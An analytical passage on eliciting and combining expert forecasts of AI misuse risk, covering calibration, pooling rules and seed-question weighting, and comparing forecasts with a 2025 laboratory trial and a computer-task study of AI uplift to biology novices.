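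The clearest evidence that AI panels are overconfident comes from Lorenz and Fritz, who tested language models and found that their ranges often missed benchmark scores the researchers already knew. Organisers can't check a human estimate of ransomware losses this way when it describes a scenario that hasn't happened yet, but they can test each panellist on ten other quantities whose true values the organisers know. If her 90% ranges are accurate, six or fewer of the ten will contain the true value only about 1.3% of the time, so a score of six is a strong sign that her other ranges are too narrow.

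Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises beforehand. They point out that even with better calibration, the experts' ranges would describe uncertainty about an average, such as the average cost of an attack, and not how much individual attacks vary. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, the method will probably underestimate the total risk, so they recommend modelling the extremes separately.

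### Discussion and misunderstanding

Five minutes of discussion narrowed the answers in the Cybench workshop, and the two groups settled on opposite views. Before discussing the easiest task, four members of one group gave answers from 27% to 35%. Afterwards they all gave 28% or 29%.

The 2022 tournament had the opposite result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Some participants later blamed the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

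The subject probably mattered too. Many people in the tournament already had opinions about human extinction, but hardly anyone has a settled opinion on how much a particular hacking puzzle would help a criminal. Discussion may therefore sway people most on questions they know little about, which are common on a misuse panel.

Convergence is good if people have exchanged facts, but it makes the panel look better informed than it is if they have only copied each other. For an average of n equally uncertain answers whose errors have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent answers is:

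n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Four people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent people. The organisers can't measure this correlation for a one-off question, but they can collect private answers before the discussion and publish them with the answers given afterwards. They could also run an experiment to see whether people move towards a group summary even when it comes with no new reasons. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* describes randomised simulations, one of which varied how far the group's summary was from the participant's own answer. A panel on AI misuse could use the same design.

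Discussion also helps by exposing misunderstandings. One Cybench participant first gave 75% for the easiest task, when everyone else gave 35% or less, and changed this to 30% after the discussion. The published answers don't include a reason for the change, but a plausible one is that the participant first read the question differently.

Murray and colleagues confirmed the two misreadings with the people concerned before discarding their answers, but the published table seems to leave those answers out, so readers can't tell how much excluding them changed the result. A better approach is to set a rule for exclusions in advance and report the estimate with and without the excluded people. A short comprehension test before the first question would be better still. For the 2022 tournament, Karger and his colleagues spent about six months on definitions, including three pages on what counted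 as an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Definitions that long remove many ambiguities, but only for people who read them carefully, and a comprehension test would also show who had done so.

### Do one person's answers fit together?

Some errors are visible without any knowledge of the truth. Rearranging the identity from the first section, with H for the harm and E for the result, gives the risk without the result that a person's other answers imply:

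P(H|not E) = (P(H) − P(H|E) × P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

Suppose a panellist gives a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional estimate of 1.5%. If she thinks the result has a 10% chance of occurring, her estimate of the risk without it must be (0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17%. The table shows what other answers would imply.

| Chance of the result | Implied risk without the result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% |
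| 10% | 0.17% |
| 19% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 40% | −0.5% |

She therefore can't give the result more than a 20% chance, because a higher figure would make the probability of harm without that result negative. An answer of 19% passes the test, but it implies that 95% of the risk comes from cases where a model reaches the score, and that the harm is about 80 times as likely in those cases as in the others. Few people would agree with that if an organiser read it back to them. Organisers should therefore show panellists the numbers their answers imply, as well as flagging impossible answers.

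People often break such rules. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants first predicted directly whether someone would act. They then answered simpler questions, and the researchers combined those answers into a second forecast. The two forecasts were consistent in 70.2% of cases, and nearly 64% of participants were inconsistent on at least one of the three questions. That is close to the 65% (1 − 0.702³) expected if the inconsistencies had occurred at random, so they don't seem to come from a careless minority.

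The participants could then revise their direct forecasts, and 30% did. Their changes fixed only 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements and made 3.5% of the consistent ones inconsistent. A general invitation to reconsider evidently does little. Pointing out the specific contradiction, as McCaslin and colleagues' survey software did, will probably work better.

Organisers must run the check on each person's answers separately, because the medians may not satisfy the identity. The last column of the next table shows the part of the baseline that comes from worlds in which the result occurs, so it can't be larger than the baseline. For the medians, this column is the product of the two medians.

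| | Baseline | Risk if the result occurs | Chance of the result | Part of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, Ana | 0.3% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Panel A, Ben | 2% | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Panel A, Carla | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 0.075% |
| **Panel A, medians** | 0.3% | 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Panel B, Dev | 0.3% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Panel B, Eva | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 0.15% |
| Panel B, Femi | 1% | 1.2% | 90% | 1.08% |
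| **Panel B, medians** | 0.3% | 1.5% | 10% | 0.15% |

The medians contradict each other on Panel A, where every respondent is consistent, and appear consistent on Panel B, where every respondent is inconsistent. Each median can come from a different person, so a reader who has only the medians can't tell whether each respondent's answers were consistent.

### Combining the answers

Even when every answer is consistent, the result can depend heavily on how the organisers combine them. Take an invented panel of five people:

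| Person | Baseline | Conditional estimate | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |

The geometric mean in the next table is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together.

| Pooling rule | Baseline | Conditional estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
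| Geometric mean | 0.27% | 0.56% | 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.28% | 1.96% | 1.5 |

The median of the five personal multipliers is 2. The same answers therefore support both the headline "AI makes attacks five times more likely" and "AI raises the risk by half".

The ratio of medians is 5 because Person 3 is in the middle of both lists and has the highest multiplier on the panel. Without Person 3, the medians would be 0.55% and 1.15%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.1. On a small panel, a ratio of medians can depend this much on one person.

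The ratio of means has a different weakness, which is that it averages the personal multipliers with each person's weight proportional to their baseline. Person 5 has 78% of the total weight, so the ratio of 1.5 mostly reflects one pessimist who thinks that AI makes little difference. The ratio of geometric means equals the geometric mean of the personal multipliers, so it gives everyone the same influence. However, a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. On four of the extinction questions in the 2022 tournament, between 3% and 6% of the answers were exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters. Replacing a zero with a tiny number doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the number chosen. If Person 1's baseline were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean of the baselines would fall from 0.27% to 0.11%, while the median wouldn't change.

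The best rule depends on what the number is for. Someone who is calculating expected deaths, and thinks each panellist is equally likely to be right, should use the mean, because even a small chance that Person 5 is right adds a lot of expected harm. Murray and colleagues follow the same logic in their simulations. They also avoid averaging the best guesses directly, because people tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, and that value is often below the average when a few of the possible values are very large.

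The median better summarizes a typical opinion, and it has a good record on ordinary questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of the tournament forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, so the finding is weaker evidence about how to combine forecasts of a rare attack. For the effect of a test result, the personal multipliers are the most direct evidence, and their range of 1 to 5 is more informative than any of the averages.

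If panellists also estimate the chance of the result, the organisers can combine their answers without contradiction. They multiply each person's conditional estimate by that person's estimate of the chance of the result, average these products, and divide by the average estimated chance of the result. For Panel A, this gives a conditional risk of about 1.8% and a baseline of 0.8%, a multiplier of 2.3. Carla has little influence on the conditional risk because she thought the result very unlikely. That seems fair, because if the result occurs, Ana and Ben will have been better forecasters of AI than she was.

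An average can also stay too close to the starting estimate when experts know different things. Suppose two experts both start with a 0.3% probability of an attack, and each learns a different fact that multiplies the odds by five. Each now estimates about 1.5%, so their average is also about 1.5%, but someone who knew both facts would estimate about 7%. The *Partial Information Framework* (2015) combines forecasts using a statistical model of such differences in information. It used forecasts of 78 events from the hundred most active forecasters in a large tournament, and even they left many questions unanswered. A panel of nine with no resolved questions provides too little data to fit such a model. Members of an AI panel have also mostly read the same few studies, so pushing their average further from the starting estimate would count the same evidence twice.

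### Weighting people by their performance

These rules all treat careful and careless forecasters alike. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to people who do well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* used a seed question about how many patients with advanced prostate cancer have complications after starting a certain drug. The main question was how many patients with one of those complications would become paralysed. A good seed question is close to the main one in this way, because someone who is accurate about one subject may know nothing about another.

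In a common version of Cooke's method, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every seed question. These percentiles form four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The organisers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the actual shares differ from the expected ones. They then calculate a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

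Two hypothetical experts each answer ten seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second expert's contain 2, 3, 3 and 2, so four true values fall outside the expert's ranges and the score is 0.10. If the second expert's narrower ranges earn twice the information score, the weights are in the ratio 0.68 to 0.20. The first expert still gets 77% of the total weight, because the second expert's precision doesn't make up for the four misses.

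Ten questions is a small number, though. By the definition of the score, about one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would get 0.10 or less by chance. *Expert Status and Performance*, which tested experts in several fields with a procedure partly based on Cooke's, used only five to ten questions per expert and rescaled the answers so that one very inaccurate answer wouldn't dominate. More questions would help, but busy virologists may not agree to answer fifty before the main survey.

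For AI misuse, the larger difficulty is finding seed questions that are relevant enough. Cybersecurity has some, such as asking for the median ransom payment in a private set of incident records. In biology, organisers could ask about the unpublished results of laboratory trials. Neither kind of question would test whether someone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the wider problem as slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes.

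The tournament data are another reason to doubt that weighting by accuracy helps. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. If the same is true of misuse risk, weighting by accuracy would barely change the average but would make it depend on fewer people. Equal weights therefore seem a sensible default for now. Seed questions are still worth asking because they show whose ranges are too narrow and let the organisers publish a weighted estimate next to the unweighted one.

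### What readers need in order to check the result

Readers can't see most of the problems above in a report that gives only a median and a confidence interval. A reader of the tournament results pointed out that the interval can be misleadingly narrow when many people round small probabilities to the same few numbers.

Organisers should publish every individual answer, without names but with a code that links each person's baseline, conditional estimate and chance of the result. Others can then check for contradictions and calculate each person's multiplier. If there was a discussion, the data should include the answers from before and after it. The main text should show the spread of the answers, for example the middle half and the extremes. It should also name the pooling rule, which the organisers should choose before they see the results. If another reasonable rule would change the multiplier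 from 5 to 2, the text should report both figures.

They also need the exact wording, including any number or example that the panellists saw first, the order of the questions, and whether the answers were percentages or odds. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires assessors to record the experts' reasons even when they use its quicker methods. In biology, organisers may have to remove details that could help an attacker, but decision-makers want reasons. Karger told 80,000 Hours that American intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts, partly because their decision-makers weren't ready to "just take a number and run".

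Finally, organisers should report who declined and who dropped out. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached, 34 didn't take part. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to join such an unusual project might also be more open to unusual ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. Nobody has tested this, but organisers could get some evidence with little effort by asking everyone who declines for just their baseline estimate. If those baselines are much lower than the panel's, the panel probably overrepresents people who were already worried.

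## Comparing the estimates with what happened

Checking and combining the answers can make the estimates consistent, but it can't show whether they are right. Waiting to see whether the harm occurs won't help much either, since even decades without an attack would barely distinguish a low risk from a somewhat higher one.

Two earlier steps are easier to test. Organisers can ask people to predict an evaluation result and score the prediction. They can also ask people how a result would change their estimates of the risk, and check whether the estimates change that way once the result is known. The strongest test of both so far is a survey attached to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

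### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, half of them from biology-related fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models. Participants were then randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models.

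The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They chose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

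| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get further without helping more of them finish. However, so few people finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

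The task rates also illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy that worried Righetti. Multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives 2% for the AI group and 1.2% for the other group, but the actual completion rates were about three times as high for the AI group and about five times as high for the other. People who managed one task were much more likely than average to manage the next, partly because nobody could attempt virus production without first passing cell culture.

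The trial can't rule out a moderate effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people in the internet group finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also lowered the threshold for virus production after the sessions ended, though before they knew who was in which group.

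Unlike a real attacker, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they couldn't study between sessions and had only eight weeks, while an attacker could take longer. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure both what a model can do and how well people use it. He notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though it isn't known whether uploading one would have helped. In cell culture, participants who uploaded more images did no better.

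### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The table shows their median answers beside the researchers' own planning assumption.

| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
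| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group, but their forecast for the AI group was too high, and chance doesn't easily explain the error. If the true completion rate had been 16%, the probability of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about 0.4%.

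Participants in the trial made a similar mistake. Between weeks two and eight, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it came to think it was helping less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The statistical support for ranking the forecasters is weak. Parry and colleagues ran four t-tests, comparing the virologists with everyone else and the superforecasters with all the experts, and none was significant at the usual 5% level. The closest compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time.

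Individual scores provide somewhat better evidence. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and identified the 15 most accurate. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance of having no virologist among the 15.

But all 12 questions concerned the same trial, in which novices did worse than almost everyone expected, so anyone who tends to give low numbers would have scored well on most of them. If the laboratory tasks had been a little easier, the virologists might have come first. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which group forecasts better in general.

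The ranking also depends on which estimate is being judged. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the ratio between their two medians was 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues estimated AI's effect on the core sequence at a factor of 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may therefore have been the best of the three groups at estimating AI's contribution, which matters most for a risk multiplier. Perhaps they forgot how hard the work is for a beginner but had a sensible idea of how much written advice would help.

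### How far the risk estimates moved

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

If people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 26 lower to nine higher would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the downward movement is probably real. Its size is much less certain. Parry and colleagues give the first survey's median as both 0.2% and 0.3%, and in a footnote they attribute the difference to whether the median covers all 77 people or only the 65 who returned. If so, leaving out 12 people can move the median as much as the trial did.

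It isn't clear that surprise at the result caused the estimates to fall. The forecasters who predicted the trial best should have been the least surprised, but six of the 15 most accurate lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The accurate group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional drop than the whole panel's. This suggests that something besides surprise was lowering the estimates, though 15 people are too few to settle the matter, and even they may have expected more from AI than the trial showed.

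Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the risk of an outbreak under several possible results. The table compares their median estimates with a calculation from Righetti's model of a biological attack. The calculation multiplies the laboratory success of science graduates and everyone else without a PhD by five or ten, and leaves the number of attempts and the skills of PhDs unchanged.

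| Success with AI in the imagined trial | Panel's median risk | Rise in the panel's estimate | Rise in Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | none | none |
| 25% | 0.7% | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 1.3% | 4.3 times | 3.7 times |

The agreement is close, considering that Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by individuals and small groups and uses a threshold of 10,000 deaths. Some forecasters may have read his study, so the estimates may not be independent. But the pattern in the panel's answers at least makes sense. In his model, most of the risk comes from trained biologists at first, so a fivefold improvement among novices should raise the total risk much less than fivefold.

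People changed their risk estimates less after seeing the real results than they had in response to hypothetical ones. In the hypothetical question, a fivefold difference in the AI group's success rate changed the median risk estimate by a factor of 2.3. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and then learned that 5.2% had, which is also about a fivefold difference. If people had responded as strongly as they did to the hypothetical results, the median risk estimate would have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.13%, but it fell only to 0.2%.

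A related comparison casts more doubt on the method, because forecasters gave different risks for nearly the same level of ability. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to assume that 25% would succeed in a repeat, the panel put the risk at 0.7%, more than twice as high.

Some of the difference may be reasonable. In the hypothetical question, only 5% of the internet group succeeded, while the forecasters had expected 12%, so the hypothetical result implied a larger contribution from AI. Anyone who knew the 2025 result would also take a jump to 25% by 2026 as a sign that models were improving very quickly. And the risk estimate was for 2028, when attackers will have much better models, so a disappointing result with 2025 models needn't lower it much. The wording may explain the rest, since asking people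 to suppose a striking result encourages them to give a more extreme estimate. The published medians don't show how much each factor contributed.

### Why the answers moved closer together

In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. In the second, the range was noticeably narrower. Parry and colleagues suggest that respondents agreed more because they had seen both the real result and each other's forecasts. Since everyone saw both, the survey can't separate the two effects.

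The trial seems unlikely to have caused most of the change in the estimates. It provided evidence about how well beginners perform in a laboratory, but almost none about how many people want to cause an epidemic, how often the police stop them or how far a virus would spread. Disagreement about beginners' skills also doesn't seem to explain why the panel was divided, because the forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18%, not very different from everyone else's. Someone who had said 0.005% had little reason to move towards 0.3% after learning that nine novices had finished, but could easily have done so after seeing that most of the panel was far above 0.005%.

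The forecasts for repeat trials show how strongly a known result can draw people's estimates towards it. After seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and the middle half of the panel gave estimates between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, one extra completion changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the results of repeat trials would be expected to vary far more than these forecasts did.

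Later surveys could separate the effect of the trial result from that of the group's forecasts by first telling a random half of the panel only the result and the other half only the forecasts.

### The fivefold rise that the later panel didn't report

In the second case, the 2025 survey, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forecasting Research Institute then found that o3 had already done so.

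TIME took this to mean that the risk might already have risen fivefold, and described the 0.3% as the experts' view before they knew what current AI could do. On this reading, a panel that answered after April 2025 should have put the risk at around 1.5%.

The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed some months later estimated 0.3%. The panel had not yet learned the disappointing result of the laboratory trial, so that result can't explain why the estimate was so low.

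Different people answered the two surveys, which could account for part of the gap. The 2025 figures are medians for 46 experts, while superforecasters made up 39% of the later panel. But superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in 2025. A few unusual members cannot explain the difference either, since three-quarters of the later panel gave 1% or less. For the change of panel to explain it, the two panels would have to come from communities with quite different views, which is possible, but nothing in their descriptions suggests it. The wording of the later question, if it had any effect, should have raised the estimate, because economic damage alone could meet the threshold.

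People may also have stopped trusting a test that a model passed years early. But the median forecaster on the later panel expected AI to more than double the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. The panel still gave the same risk as the earlier experts, who had not assumed any such result.

After the first survey, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse to their leading models. These could also justify a figure somewhat below 1.5%, but probably not a complete return to 0.3%. When the experts gave their low estimate with safeguards, they also assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders, which wasn't yet in force.

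The later respondents may also have known the earlier number, 0.3%, which the institute had published in July 2025. Those without a firm view could easily have started from it.

The remaining explanation is that people overstate how much they will react when they answer conditional questions. The survey asked them to suppose a test result and say how it would change the risk. The actual result was one piece of news among many, and months then passed without an attack, so people who would have called it alarming in advance had time to get used to it. The laboratory trial supports this explanation. In that trial, most of the same people answered before and after, and their estimates moved about half as far as their hypothetical answers implied (on a logarithmic scale).

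Exaggerated conditional answers probably explain part of the gap, and differences between the panels explain another part. The evidence doesn't allow a more exact division, but it does make TIME's reading hard to defend as a description of what experts believed in the summer of 2025. People can also react too little to news, so this doesn't show that 0.3% was the correct risk and 1.5% was wrong. Surveying the original experts again, as the institute planned, would remove the differences between panels and leave far fewer possible explanations.

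### A fourfold gain on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology problems that need only a computer, with models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical training and programming experience typically did one longer coding or design task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

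Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The researchers' headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology design task for which the novices had already received the key scientific paper. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

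A panel told only about this study would have had good reason to raise its risk estimate. In Righetti's model, multiplying the laboratory success of both less trained groups by four nearly doubles the annual risk, from 0.17% to 0.33%. Multiplying by 1.4 instead, the factor Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, raises it only to 0.19%. The first calculation assumes that a gain at the computer carries over fully to the laboratory, and the trial gives little reason to believe that it does.

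The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Even with AI, the novices in the computer study got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, often without knowing it. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. A mistake that would lose one mark on a benchmark can spoil all the later steps in a laboratory, and the person may not find out for days.

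Organisers can show forecasters the computer result, ask them to predict a laboratory trial with the same models, and then ask them to estimate the risk under different outcomes of that trial. Once the laboratory result is known, the computer result adds little to estimates of the danger from those models. A computer study may still give an early sign of the danger from later models, because it is much quicker to repeat than a laboratory trial.

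### Why the next trial may come out differently

A lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain only by doing the work, may help explain why the beginners in the AI group did poorly at DNA assembly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice also contributed.

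Before starting the assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many of them had ordered extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had used both suitable pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if the rate is calculated from the original 56.

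If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. This is probably too optimistic, because people who choose well are likely to be better at the practical work too. But the researchers, from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. So part of what held the participants back in 2025 was a fault in the models that is now disappearing.

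*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But 93% of that group failed to complete the core sequence, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle over eight weeks. This argument and part of the transcript analysis came from SecureBio, which also developed the Virology Capabilities Test and so has some stake in whether benchmark scores predict real ability.

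These findings make the panel's forecasts for repeat trials look low. The median forecaster expected success with AI to reach only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just overestimated AI and may have overcorrected. They also made these predictions before the transcript analysis existed.

Active Site has committed to repeating the trial. With about 60 people in each group, a repeat would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if 25% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished. If only 11% of the AI group finished, it would need roughly 650 people in each group for the same chance. A repeat with as many participants as the original could therefore show that the forecasters had been much too cautious, but it couldn't confirm that they were right. Smaller trials would be even less useful. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift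 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that include two laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants.

Righetti would like a trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. In the METR post, he argues that the shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money. He also argues that recording predictions in advance made the result much easier to interpret. Without those predictions, readers might have taken a difference of one completion between the groups as confirming what they already believed.

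Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major AI harms nor its weekly automated forecasts repeat the comparison in biology.

The automated forecasts will soon allow another test of conditional answers, with language models in place of people. Once the March 2027 score on the general index of AI ability is known, the Forecasting Research Institute can give the same models the latest news, ask for the risks again and compare the results with their conditional estimates from September. Newer models will probably have replaced some of them on the panel by then, so the institute would have to keep the old ones available.
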